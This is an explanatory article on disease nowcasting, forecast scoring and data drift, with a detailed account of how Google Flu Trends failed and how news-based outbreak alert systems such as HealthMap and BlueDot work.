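# Lessons from failed disease nowcasting for AI systems that advise on emergencies

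## Nowcasts, forecasts and the emergency measures that follow from them

Disease nowcasting means estimating how much of a disease is present now from data that are still arriving. Health agencies learn of illness through doctors, laboratories and hospitals, which take time to report. A patient may fall ill on Monday, see a doctor on Wednesday and enter the national figures the following week. The sociologist Matthew Salganik explains in *Forecasting and nowcasting*, a section of his social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, that the word combines "now" and "forecasting". Economists nowcast GDP and inflation in much the same way. In *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023) trace the statistical methods to insurers, who had to work with incomplete counts of claims.

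Since 2008, computer systems have estimated current levels of disease, warned of new outbreaks or predicted the course of epidemics. Several were badly wrong when governments most needed them. Google Flu Trends, which estimated American flu from search queries, is the best-known failure, but some of the others influenced lockdowns and border rules. An AI system that advises a government in an emergency would have to rely on the same disease counts, which arrive late and keep changing.

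### Four kinds of output from one epidemic week

Suppose an unfamiliar fever is spreading in a city. On Monday a program that scans news sites flags a local report that several children from one school are in hospital. This is an *outbreak alert*, a signal that an unusual disease event may be under way, without an estimate of its size. By Friday evening the city's health agency has laboratory reports for 28 people who fell ill that day. Its statisticians know that only about a fifth of cases usually reach them on the day of illness, so their *nowcast*, an estimate of how many people fell ill that day, is 140. Their *forecast* is that, with 95% probability, between 100 and 200 people will fall ill on the following Friday. The mayor is thinking of closing the schools. The agency's modellers calculate that new cases would fall to 60 a day within a month if the schools closed and children halved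 their contacts, and would rise to 900 a day if nothing changed. These two figures are *scenario projections*, which describe what would happen under stated assumptions without predicting that those assumptions will hold.

People, and often newspapers, call all of these except the alert "predictions", but the differences between them determine what counts as a mistake. If 260 people fall ill on the following Friday, the forecast was wrong, but if the mayor leaves the schools open, the figure of 60 is neither right nor wrong, because it assumed they would close. Kerr, Borchering and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*, noting that analysts can check nowcasts and forecasts against later data, but that scenario projections are hard to check because their assumptions almost never come true in full.

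Scenario projections are hard to evaluate, but it can be done. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub combined projections from several research teams. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) first checked whether the scenarios' assumptions had matched events, then scored the models only on the weeks when those assumptions were roughly right. The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before a new variant that they had not included became dominant. The Hub withheld one round of projections because Omicron had invalidated that round's assumptions before publication.

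*Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) treats the nowcast as a special case of the forecast. This makes sense because the nowcaster is guessing a number that the agency can't publish yet, for example a figure for last Friday that will come out next month. The two usually differ in time scale. *Infectious disease surveillance needs for the United States* (Lipsitch, Bassett and colleagues, 2023) puts forecasts at days to weeks ahead and scenario models at months to years.

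An alert needs a different kind of checking, and people do most of it. *Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine at the World Health Organization (WHO). An analyst finds, for example, a news article about unexpected deaths among people with vomiting and diarrhoea. The analyst compares it with other reports and with past disease in the same province, then consults WHO's cholera specialists. If the report still looks unusual, WHO asks the national authorities about it. WHO calls it an "event" and assesses the risk only after they confirm it. Very few reports get that far. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that South Korea's disease control agency screened 99,945 media articles between June and October 2023 and found 425 events, or 0.4%. A more sensitive filter would catch some outbreaks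 sooner, but staff would have to investigate many more false alarms.

### Reporting delay and its correction

The imagined agency used division to estimate 140 cases from 28 reports. The table shows the whole week as it stood on Friday evening, first with the usual delay and then with slower laboratories.

| Day of illness | Cases in the end | Usual share reported by Friday | Reported, usual delay | Corrected | Reported, slow laboratories | Corrected with the usual share |
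|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 100 | 100% | 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Tuesday | 110 | 90% | 99 | 110 | 88 | 98 |
| Wednesday | 120 | 75% | 90 | 120 | 72 | 96 |
| Thursday | 130 | 50% | 65 | 130 | 39 | 78 |
| Friday | 140 | 20% | 28 | 140 | 14 | 70 |

With the usual delay, the raw reports fall from 100 to 28 even though the epidemic is growing. Dividing each day's count by the share of reports that has normally arrived by then recovers the rise. Johnson, Tang and colleagues built a free software package around this calculation, with the shares estimated from earlier weeks (*Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, 2026). The same distortion occurs in real outbreaks. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) reports that the growth rate computed from the raw counts of the last few weeks was substantially lower than the rate computed after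 correction.

The correction assumes that this week's delay resembles the delay in the weeks from which the shares came. In the last two columns of the table, the laboratories have fallen behind, and only 10% of Friday's cases have arrived instead of 20%. The statisticians don't know this, so they divide by the old shares and get a series that falls from 95 to 70 while real cases are rising. Their estimate for Friday is half the real number. If the laboratories had sped up instead, and 40% of Friday's cases had already arrived, the same division would have produced 280 cases and a false surge.

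In Saxony in November 2021, COVID-19 patients overwhelmed the hospitals, reporting broke down, and the share of hospitalisations reported promptly dropped rather suddenly. Most of the eight nowcasting methods that Wolffram and colleagues were running side by side came out too low, and so did their average. The epidemic itself caused the failure, because the hospitals were too full to report on time. The organisers knew of the trouble and posted a warning on their website, though no formula had prompted them to. Two months later, the authorities in Bremen deleted a batch of apparently faulty hospital records, and nowcasts issued just before the deletion turned out far too high.

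Statisticians can make the shares follow recent weeks more closely by using less history, but the best amount of history depends on the data. Johnson and colleagues found that on German data their method did worse with half as much history, because the estimated shares became noisy, and better with twice as much. On English norovirus data, versions that used a longer history to estimate a separate delay for each weekday did worse, apparently because the delay had changed over that period.

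### Scoring an estimate that comes with a range

The city's forecast for the following Friday was 100 to 200, with 95% probability. Statisticians call such a range a *prediction interval*. A single miss proves little, since good 95% intervals should miss one time in twenty. Evaluators therefore collect many intervals and compute their *coverage*, the share that contained the observed value. Coverage is a test of *calibration*, the broader property of agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Bosse, Gruson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R*, call a forecaster overconfident when the intervals are too narrow and miss too often.

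Overconfidence is common in this field and can be large. For weekly COVID-19 cases, Howerton and colleagues found that the 95% intervals of the median team in the Scenario Modeling Hub contained the observed number only 40% of the time. The *ensemble*, which combined the projections of all teams, reached 79%. Most of the German nowcasts were also overconfident. The two German methods with the best coverage based the width of their intervals on the errors of their past nowcasts, whereas most of the others based it on the model's assumptions, an approach that is unreliable if the model is wrong.

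Coverage alone is easy to cheat. An interval from zero to the whole population of the city will always contain the answer and tell the mayor nothing. The *interval score* therefore charges for width as well as for misses. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, give it in a form that comes to

$$\text{interval score} = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times d$$

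where $l$ and $u$ are the lower and upper ends of the interval, $d$ is the distance by which the outcome falls outside it (zero if it falls inside), and $\alpha$ is the probability left outside, 0.05 for a 95% interval. Lower is better. Suppose that 260 people fall ill on the following Friday. The interval of 100 to 200 has a width of 100 and missed by 60, and 2 divided by 0.05 is 40, so the score is 100 + 40 × 60 = 2,500. A more cautious agency that had said 50 to 300 would score 250, its width alone.

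In a week with 150 cases, the narrow interval would have scored better, with 100 points against the wider interval's 250 (lower is better). If all misses are this size, the narrow interval scores better on average as long as misses come less often than once in sixteen weeks. A miss adds 2,400 points, which spread over sixteen weeks is 150 a week, the same amount that the narrower width takes off the score. The score is also "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they believe.

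Forecasters usually publish several intervals and a median, the value they think as likely to be too high as too low. The *weighted interval score* (WIS) averages the lot:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K + \frac{1}{2}} \left( \frac{1}{2}\,|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2} \times \text{interval score}_k \right)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $m$ the median and $K$ the number of intervals. The weights reduce the heavy penalties of the widest intervals, so the score is in ordinary units, here people. With a median of 150 and only the 95% interval, the narrow forecast scores about 78 and the cautious one about 41. A forecast of 150 with no range would score 110, which is its error. The American COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked its teams for eleven intervals, from 10% to 98%, and the German nowcasters submitted three.

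A WIS of 78 means little without the score of a *baseline*, a very simple forecast such as "same as last week" that a complex model ought to beat. For the German nowcasts, the baseline was each day's uncorrected figure, and most methods removed roughly 80% of its error. But a weak baseline makes every model look better. An earlier study of the norovirus data had used last week's counts as its baseline, and Johnson and colleagues found that this scored more than twice as badly as their own division method. Compared with the division method, one of the complex models still cut the score by 35%, and another by only 11%.

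None of these scores accounts for the consequences of an error. The WIS penalizes an overestimate and an equally large underestimate by the same amount, but being 60 hospital beds short is different from having 60 to spare. Bracher and colleagues concede that the choice of score could reasonably depend on such consequences.

### Three ways in which the data can drift

A calibrated record covers the past. *Data drift* is a change, after someone has built a model, in its inputs or in their relation to the thing estimated, and it can make that record worthless within days. Three kinds matter for epidemics:

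- The inputs change. The fever spreads from schools to nursing homes, and a model fitted mostly to children now receives reports about people in their eighties.
- The relation between the inputs and the disease changes. A milder variant arrives, and a thousand confirmed cases lead to fewer hospital admissions than before.
- The measuring procedure changes. People start testing themselves at home, and the laboratory counts fall while infections do not.

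Reviews of medical AI have formal names for the first two. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of the inputs $X$ that leaves the probability of the outcome $Y$ given $X$ the same, and concept shift as a change in that probability. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) puts changes of measurement in a separate category and adds changes of definition, such as the revision of the sepsis criteria, which changed which patients were labelled as having sepsis. A new definition affects a nowcaster much as a new measuring procedure does. In Bit by Bit's *Drifting*, Salganik cites the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan's advice to keep the measure the same when measuring change.

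The best single method in the German comparison failed in the second way. It estimated hospitalisations from confirmed cases, assuming that the ratio between them stayed roughly constant. In January 2022 the less severe Omicron variant replaced Delta. The ratio fell, and the method's nowcasts rose too high, in a bump that no other method showed. The other methods used only hospital reports, so they did not need that ratio to hold, but they did assume a steady reporting delay, which was the assumption that had failed in Saxony.

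Drift in the measuring procedure is perhaps the hardest to detect from the data alone, because case counts can fall when there are fewer tests as well as when there are fewer infections. Lipsitch and colleagues describe how the meaning of American case counts changed with the supply of tests, each jurisdiction's reporting rules, and people's reasons for getting tested or avoiding it. Officials came to rely more on hospital admissions and deaths, which track infections more consistently but arrive later. Testing a random sample of the population avoids most of the problem, but only the United Kingdom and Luxembourg did so on a large scale.

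### Binding measures and incomplete counts

Many decisions based on a nowcast can be corrected if the nowcast is wrong. A health service that sends ventilators to the wrong region can move them a few days later. A *coercive measure* is one backed by legal force, such as a curfew, a quarantine or a border closure. It binds everyone it covers at once, including people who would never have infected anybody. It is also hard to undo, because a restaurant that went bankrupt under a closure order does not reopen when the order is lifted.

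Governments often have to decide on such measures from the newest figures, which are the least reliable. In November 2021, Germany made the seven-day hospitalisation rate its main guide to restrictions, with thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 per 100,000 inhabitants. *On the assessment of the ability of measurements, nowcasts, and forecasts* describes the restrictions based on this rate as severe. Under Germany's rules, officials applied the thresholds to the figure first published for each day and ignored later additions. Wolffram and colleagues found that this first figure included only 50–60% of the hospitalisations eventually counted in it. After two weeks it included about 85%, and even after 70 days there were still corrections of more than 3% to come. Part of the gap arose because the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, counted patients under the date on which a local authority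 registered their positive test, and many of them entered hospital days later. The institute defended this definition as a compromise between timeliness and data quality.

The shortfall varied between states. On average, first figures were more than 75% complete in Bremen and less than 50% complete in Saxony, so a published rate of 3 meant a final rate below 4 in Bremen and above 6 in Saxony. The same published rate could therefore trigger the same restrictions in both states on the same day, even though Saxony had at least 50% more serious illness. A constant shortfall would have done little harm, because a lower threshold could allow for it.

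Governments cannot safely wait for complete data when an epidemic is growing fast. In May 2022, mpox cases in England were growing exponentially at a rate of about 0.3 per day. At that rate, a government that waited a week for better figures would then face about eight times as many new cases a day.

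## Google Flu Trends, 2008–2015

In November 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used Google searches to nowcast *influenza-like illness* (ILI), meaning fever with a cough or sore throat. The official American figures come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each week a network of doctors and clinics reports to the CDC how many patients it saw and how many of them had ILI, and the CDC publishes the percentage with ILI one to two weeks later. Google estimated the same percentage with a delay of about a day.

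Flu Trends ran for almost seven years and failed badly twice. It missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, and in the winter of 2012/13 its estimates of flu were far higher than the official figures. An accurate early estimate would probably have been more useful to officials on those two occasions than at any other time while Flu Trends was running.

### Choosing 45 queries out of 50 million

The method, which Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, set out, required no knowledge of influenza. It had four steps:

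1. The team took the 50 million most common queries in the United States and counted how often people typed each one, week by week and state by state, between 2003 and 2008. Only the exact wording counted, so "flu indications" and "indications of the flu" were two different queries. Dividing each count by all searches in that place and week gave a *query fraction*.
2. They tested every query separately in each of the CDC's nine regions, where they had 128 weeks of official figures. They fitted a model to 96 of these weeks, used it to estimate the other 32, and measured the correlation between the estimates and the official percentages. They did this four times, so that every week was held out once. With 50 million queries and nine regions, this came to 450 million models.
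3. They ranked the queries by average correlation and added together the query fractions of the best two, the best three and so on. The sum of the best 45 matched the held-out weeks most closely.
4. They fitted one final equation to all 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions).

The equation was

$$\text{logit}(P) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon$$

where $P$ is the share of doctor visits that are for ILI, $Q$ is the share of searches that use one of the 45 queries, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The logit of a share $p$ is the logarithm of its odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and using it keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%. The fit determines $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$. If $\beta_1$ were 1 and both shares small, the estimate would roughly double whenever the share of flu searches doubled, for instance from 2% of visits to 4%. It would double for any reason at all, including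 a frightening news report.

The team tested the model on 42 later weeks of data it had kept aside, from March 2007 to May 2008, and found an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. The result is impressive, but the test covered only one more winter, also an ordinary one.

The weakness was that 50 million candidate queries were tested against only 1,152 data points, which came from just four winters in regions whose flu seasons largely coincide. If one unrelated query in a million happened to rise and fall with flu over those winters, there would be 50 such queries, enough to fill all 45 places. A model is *overfitting* when it matches accidents of its past data that will not recur.

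Ginsberg and colleagues had some protection against pure luck, since a query had to do well in nine regions and on held-out weeks. They had much less against queries that really do go with winter. "High school basketball" made the top 100. Of the 55 queries ranked just below the chosen 45, 19 had nothing to do with flu, and the fit dropped steeply when the team added number 81, "oscar nominations". Basketball comes back every winter in every region, so it passes a test on held-out winter weeks just as flu does. (Some later accounts have the engineers removing such queries by hand, but the paper describes only the cut-off at 45.)

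All 45 of the chosen search queries looked medical, and the team took this as a sign that the method worked. But searches about bronchitis can rise because it is winter, not because flu is spreading, and critics later called this first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". The CDC published no figures outside the flu season, so the team left those weeks out of the fitting and let the model produce unvalidated estimates for them. Nobody could know how it would perform in an epidemic that began in April.

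### The missed wave of spring 2009

In April 2009 a new H1N1 influenza virus, known as swine flu, spread from Mexico to the United States. Doctor visits for ILI jumped across much of the country in the week ending 2 May. Google's national estimates for May to August stayed below the normal level for a period without an epidemic.

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, measured how much the model had missed. For each week, they subtracted the estimated percentage of visits that would have been for influenza-like illness (ILI) without an epidemic from the reported percentage, then added up the differences over the wave. The total excess was 10.3 percentage points in the official data and 0.3 in Google's model. In New York City, which had its worst epidemic of the decade, ILI accounted for 14.3% of emergency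 department visits in the peak week, while Google's estimate for New York State never rose above 1.4%. The city's health department gets its emergency data with a delay of about one day, so Google was no faster there either.

Flu Trends underestimated the pandemic in every region, though some textbooks say its estimates were too high. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned that panic among healthy people might exaggerate the estimates. Many people did search for "swine flu", but the model did not include that query because its queries were chosen for matching past flu seasons, and "swine flu" had not matched them.

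*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), Google's own evaluation, explains much of the shortfall. It found that searches about complications of flu, such as bronchitis and "pnumonia" (a common misspelling), had supplied 48% of the original model's search volume. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches than the model's past data implied for that amount of illness, while searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked the official figures closely. The relation between the inputs and the disease had changed. The official measure may have shifted too, because people with fairly mild illness went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks than they did later.

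For the first wave, which Cook and colleagues dated from 29 March to 2 August, the correlation between the original model and the official data was only 0.29. They excluded the weeks of 27 April and 3 May from this calculation because of "tremendous media attention". National visits for ILI peaked in the first of those weeks. Olson and colleagues, who started their count on 26 April and kept both weeks, got an $R^2$ (the square of the correlation) of 0.91, whereas a correlation of 0.29 gives an $R^2$ of about 0.08. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of weeks, so excluding the two weeks did not make the original model look better, at least on this measure. It did remove from the test the intense media attention that Ginsberg and colleagues had worried about.

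In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 queries and was fitted to data that included the first months of the pandemic. Cook and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between the new model's estimates and the official figures for the first wave, but the model had been fitted to those figures. The autumn wave tested it on new data, and it did fairly well, estimating a national peak of 7.1% of visits against an official 7.7%. In New York City, however, its estimates peaked three weeks before the actual wave. Cook and colleagues concluded that both models had performed well before and during the pandemic. Olson and colleagues objected that this conclusion relied on correlation, which can be high even when the estimates are far too low.

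### Two years of overestimates

From August 2011 Google Flu Trends switched to overestimating flu. In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found that Google's estimate was above the CDC's in 100 of the 108 weeks up to the start of September 2013. The public noticed only in the winter of 2012/13, when flu was fairly severe and New York State declared a public health emergency. Google's estimates peaked at 10.6% of visits, three weeks after the official figures peaked at 6.1%. By the threshold that Olson and colleagues used for the start of an epidemic, Google's flu season began eight weeks before the official one both that winter and the winter before.

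Olson and colleagues' national figures for three epidemics show that correlation gives little information about size. The $R^2$ in the second row covers the whole 2009/10 season.

| Epidemic | Google model | Peak, official | Peak, Google | Excess, official | Excess, Google | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Original | 2.7% | 1.5% | 10.3 | 0.3 | 0.91 |
| Autumn 2009 | Updated | 7.7% | 7.1% | 59.2 | 43.8 | 0.98 |
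| Winter 2012/13 | Updated | 6.1% | 10.6% | 27.3 | 73.2 | 0.90 |

In 2012/13 Google's estimate of the excess was 2.7 times the official one, but $R^2$ was still 0.90. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together. If the official percentages in four weeks were 2, 3, 6 and 4, estimates twice as high (4, 6, 12 and 8) would correlate with them perfectly. The error shows up in the slope of a line fitted to Google's estimates against the official figures. The slope should be close to 1, but in 2012/13 it was 1.91, so each additional percentage point in the official data came with almost two in Google's.

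Google's engineers could have seen trouble a year earlier if they had looked at relative errors. In the first week of 2012, the estimate was about 65% too high. But Google judged its model by raw errors, and because there was little flu at the time, the raw error was only about a fifth as large as the one a year later. Cook and colleagues had written that Google updated its models annually. According to InformationWeek's *How Google Flu Trends Blew It*, the company acknowledged in 2013 that it had not, because the 2009 model had been performing well.

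A much simpler model would have been more accurate than Google Flu Trends. Lazer and colleagues compared the models' *mean absolute error*, the average size of the miss in either direction. Google's was 0.486 percentage points. A model that used only older CDC figures and the time of year had an error of 0.311, and adding Google's estimates to that model reduced it to 0.232. Even three-week-old CDC figures were a better guide to current flu levels than Google's estimates. Large overestimates also tended to persist from one week to the next, so anyone comparing Google's estimates with the CDC's reports as they came in could have subtracted much of the error.

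Lazer and colleagues define "big data hubris" as the assumption that a very large dataset can replace traditional data collection rather than supplement it. Ginsberg and colleagues had written that their system was not designed to replace traditional surveillance, but the engineers built it to use no official reports between refits.

### Why the estimates ran high

Google blamed news coverage. In a statement quoted by eWeek, the company reported more flu-related searches in early 2013 than ever before, and its engineers supposed that many came from people who were worried but healthy. The system already had a filter for sudden surges in searching, but InformationWeek reported that Google had expected such surges to last between three days and a week, and in 2012/13 they lasted for months. *When Google got flu wrong* (Butler, 2013) reported that outside researchers had offered the same explanation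 early on.

The 2009 repair may have made this problem worse, though nobody has shown that it did. Only 14% of the original 45 queries contained the word "flu", and they supplied 2% of the search volume. In the updated model, 72% of the queries contained the word, and they supplied 38% of the volume. Relying on such searches presumably helps a model detect an unfamiliar flu sooner, but also makes its estimates easier to distort when a familiar flu is in the headlines.

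Lazer and colleagues find the media explanation "tenuous". It doesn't account for the large proportional errors of 2011/12. Google supported it with a chart of news coverage and errors. The chart is labelled as beginning in 2004, but its coverage data seem to start only in 2010. It therefore leaves out the bird flu scare of 2005/06 and the swine flu scare of 2009, when coverage was probably heavier and the updated model's errors were small. But Google had fitted the updated model to data from both scares, so those small errors don't prove that it could stay accurate during a new one.

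Lazer and colleagues suspect that changes to Google's search engine contributed to the model's errors. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest related searches, and in February 2012 that it was listing possible diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Someone who typed "flu" might now see a suggestion about flu treatments and click on it. The model could then count another flu-related search, although nobody else had fallen ill. Lazer and colleagues use the term "algorithm dynamics" for such effects, in which the company changes its product for commercial reasons and so alters the data that the model depends on. Google, which owned the model, was therefore causing drift in the model's measuring procedure.

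The timing fits, since the long run of overestimates began about two months after the first change. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, also rose and fell with Google's errors. But this evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the queries in its models, so outsiders could not check whether they included these searches. The few examples it released appear to have been misleading. Google also labelled a file of past estimates as coming from the 2009 model when it contained the 2008 model's results. Lazer and colleagues could establish this only by using an archived copy of the website. When they tried to ask Google about this and another inconsistency, they could not find anyone to contact.

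Both causes may have contributed to the overestimates. Olson and colleagues raise a third possible cause, that the epidemics differed in timing and in patients' ages from those in the fitting data. Nobody outside Google has been able to measure how much each contributed, and the causes remain unproven mainly because of the company's secrecy.

For the 2013/14 season, Google damped the search spikes that it attributed to media coverage and changed its statistical method. The estimates came down, but by March 2014 they had been too high in 23 of 31 weeks. Lazer and colleagues put the peak estimate about 30% above the CDC's, while Martin, Xu and Yasui put it 9% above in *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* (2014). Lazer and colleagues also warned that a model that discounts searches during heavy news coverage could miss a severe epidemic, which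 would also get heavy coverage.

### "Same as last week"

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Flu Trends with one of the simplest possible baselines, a rule predicting that this week's percentage of visits for influenza-like illness will equal the CDC's figure for last week. From March 2007 to August 2015, every week for which Google's estimates exist, the rule's mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points and Google's was 0.38. Updating the model in 2009 did not reduce Google's error, which was also 0.38 from then on.

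They call the rule the *recency heuristic* and argue that people facing rapid change tend to rely on their latest experience, which in an unstable world can work better than a complex model fitted to years of data. The rule has no parameters to fit, so it can't overfit. Its estimates were one week behind when swine flu arrived, whereas Google's model missed the whole wave.

Some of the rule's advantage came from hindsight. The main comparison used the CDC's final figures, which include late reports that nobody had at the time. With the figures as first published, the error was 0.27 for the rule, 0.42 for Google and 0.24 for a regression with two parameters. The CDC published each week's figure on the following Friday, so on a Wednesday the newest official number described the week before last, while Google already had an estimate for the current week. The purpose of Flu Trends was to show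 a rise before the official data did, which a rule that repeats the last official figure can never do.

The journal printed several commentaries. Castle (2021), in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, agreed that forecasters should test complex models against simple rules, but argued that the rule won because it adapts and that its simplicity mattered little. If visits for ILI hover around 2% for years, then jump to 5% and stay there, a model built around the old average will be about 3 points too low every week until someone refits it. The rule will be 3 points too low only once, because the next week it starts from 5%. However, it also copies any random error in last week's figure. A complex model could be designed to adapt in the same way, and some very simple models, such as one that always predicts the long-run average, don't adapt at all.

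Castle also pointed out that the rule fails when an epidemic grows exponentially. If cases double every week, "same as last week" always gives half the true number. This error is small for American flu in most weeks, because case numbers change slowly, but it would matter a great deal early in a pandemic.

The third objection was that overfitting is avoidable. With 10,000 candidate variables and a significance threshold of 1 in 10,000, a modeller would keep about one irrelevant variable by chance. That is correct, but the same threshold would let through about 5,000 irrelevant queries from Google's 50 million, so the modeller would need a far stricter threshold. No threshold would remove "high school basketball", because its correlation with flu is not due to chance. The correlation would hold in normal winters but fail in a spring pandemic.

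In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues distinguish between testing a model on held-out data from the same population, which is standard in machine learning, and testing it on a different population, such as a future one exposed to a new virus. Reducing 50 million queries to 45 had not protected Google's model against this kind of change, and they doubt that stricter thresholds or averaging several models would have done so.

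They also tried versions of the rule that follow the trend:

$$p_t = o_{t-1} + a \times (o_{t-1} - o_{t-2})$$

Here $p_t$ is the prediction for this week, $o_{t-1}$ and $o_{t-2}$ are the official figures for the previous two weeks, and $a$ is the share of the latest change that the forecaster expects to see again. With $a = 0$ this is the original rule. With $a = 1$ a rise from 2% to 3% leads to a prediction of 4%, which partly answers the objection about growth. On the flu data, neither $a = 1$ nor a fitted value of 0.44 reduced the mean absolute error by much. Other commentators had asked for a measure of uncertainty around the single number, which the reply left to future research. An official using the rule would therefore not know how far to trust last week's figure as a guide to this week.

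The two sides ended up fairly close on the general question. Katsikopoulos and colleagues accept that complex models perform better in some conditions and want research into which ones. They are firmer about transparency, arguing that citizens affected by a model's output have a right to understand how it led to a decision. Flu Trends would not have met that standard even in the years when its estimates were accurate.

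### What the searches still added

Adding search data to official flu data usually gives better estimates than official data alone. That comparison is a better test of whether the searches were useful than the fact that old official data beat Flu Trends.

Martin and colleagues found a correction simple enough to do by hand. They ignored the level of Google's estimate and used only its change since the week before, multiplied by 0.65:

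$$\text{corrected estimate} = \text{last week's CDC figure} \times (1 + 0.65 \times \text{relative change in Google's estimate})$$

If the CDC reported 4% for last week and Google's estimate has since risen by 25%, from 8% to 10%, the correction multiplies that rise by 0.65 and increases the CDC figure by the resulting 16.25%, to about 4.7%. The result is the same even if Google's estimates are double the true level in both weeks, because the correction uses only the relative change between them. For 2012/13, this gives a peak of 5.9%, close to the official 6.1%, and places it one week late, compared with three weeks late for Google's estimate. Data from before that season give almost the same multiplier (0.66), so the correction was available before the failure. Google's own fix came more than nine months after the false peak.

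Most of the improvement in the corrected estimate came from the CDC's official figure. Over 2010–13, the sum of squared errors was 177.4 for Google's raw estimates, 17.0 for last week's CDC figure on its own and 12.1 for the corrected estimate. Adding search data to the CDC's data therefore reduced the error by a little over a quarter. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (2014) reports a similar benefit for a constantly refitted model. Adding Google's data cut that model's mean absolute error by 16% to 53%, depending on how much history each refit used.

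The fullest defence of Flu Trends is *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019). Kandula and Shaman argue that critics had judged it against goals it was never meant to meet, and had compared it with final official figures that nobody had at the time. They trained a standard machine-learning model on Google's estimates and recent official figures, as first published, and used it to nowcast the current week. Excluding 2012/13, the model's mean squared error was 0.215, which was 44% lower than the 0.382 for Google's estimates alone. Without search data, the error was 0.301.

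Kandula and Shaman also write that the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's first release, but their tables show that the first release was closer to the final figure in four of the five seasons. The 0.301 appears to be the error of a forecast made from official data before that release. The corrected estimates did arrive about a week earlier than the first release.

Their results for 2012/13, the season when the searches went wrong, are the most instructive for emergency use. The correction cut Google's mean squared error from 5.753 to 0.617, but official data alone gave 0.431. A nowcaster would therefore have done slightly better without the searches, even with the correction.

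Google adopted its critics' approach in the last year of Flu Trends. Santillana (2014) had proposed a method that reselects its queries and refits its model every week as new CDC data arrive. In October 2014 a Google engineer, Stefansen (2014), conceded in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* that the service had "significantly overpredicted" in 2012/13, and announced a model that would use CDC data during the season. Kandula and Shaman found that the new model was not a marked improvement on the earlier ones, though it was in use for only one season.

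On 20 August 2015 Google stopped publishing estimates. *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) announced that Google would instead pass its search data directly to the CDC and to research groups at Columbia University and Boston Children's Hospital, which could build their own models. The announcement gave no reason for the closure. Kandula and Shaman, who work at Columbia, report that their search-based nowcasts had no large errors in the winters of 2017/18 and 2018/19, when flu outbreaks in the United States were unusually large and long.

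## HealthMap, BlueDot and outbreak alerts drawn from news reports

Google Flu Trends could only measure a disease that its engineers already knew about. Other programs search the news for the first reports of any outbreak, even of a disease that has no name yet. Their alerts don't estimate how many people are ill.

ProMED, the oldest of the well-known services, started in 1994 and relies on experts around the world to send in and check reports of outbreaks. HealthMap, which Boston Children's Hospital launched in 2006, uses software to do most of the reading. BlueDot, a Canadian company, sells its alerts to clients and adds data on air travel. The recorded dates only weakly support journalists' claims that HealthMap spotted the 2014 Ebola epidemic before the WHO and that BlueDot spotted COVID-19 before anyone else.

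### From a news story to a point on a map

Suppose a local paper reports that several children from one school are in hospital with a fever. Ahmed, Oviedo-Orta and colleagues (2015), in *Surveillance for Neisseria meningitidis Disease Activity and Transmission Using Information Technology*, describe what HealthMap does with such a story:

1. *Collection.* The program regularly queries news services such as Google News and Baidu. It also takes in WHO notices, ProMED's emails, social media posts and reports from the public.
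2. *Tagging.* It compares the text with dictionaries of about 250 diseases and 25,000 places. Usually this yields only a country or a province, and an analyst adds the school later.
3. *Filtering.* It breaks the text into single words and short runs of words, then uses tens of thousands of earlier articles to calculate how likely the story is to be relevant. An article about "election fever" should score low. The program sorts stories into five categories and shows only two of them, "Breaking News" and "Warning", on the public map.
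4. *Grouping.* If thirty newspapers print the same agency story, the map should show one event. The program compares each new article with recent ones by headline, disease, place and time, and hides it behind an earlier article if the two are similar enough.

HealthMap's alerts appear on its public map as soon as the software has finished. Analysts then check them, and their corrections are used to train the software. According to *Geographical tracking and mapping of coronavirus disease COVID-19*, BlueDot's software reads news in 65 languages along with blogs, forums and animal disease networks, and epidemiologists examine the results before clients receive them. Checking the results first takes longer but spares clients some false alarms.

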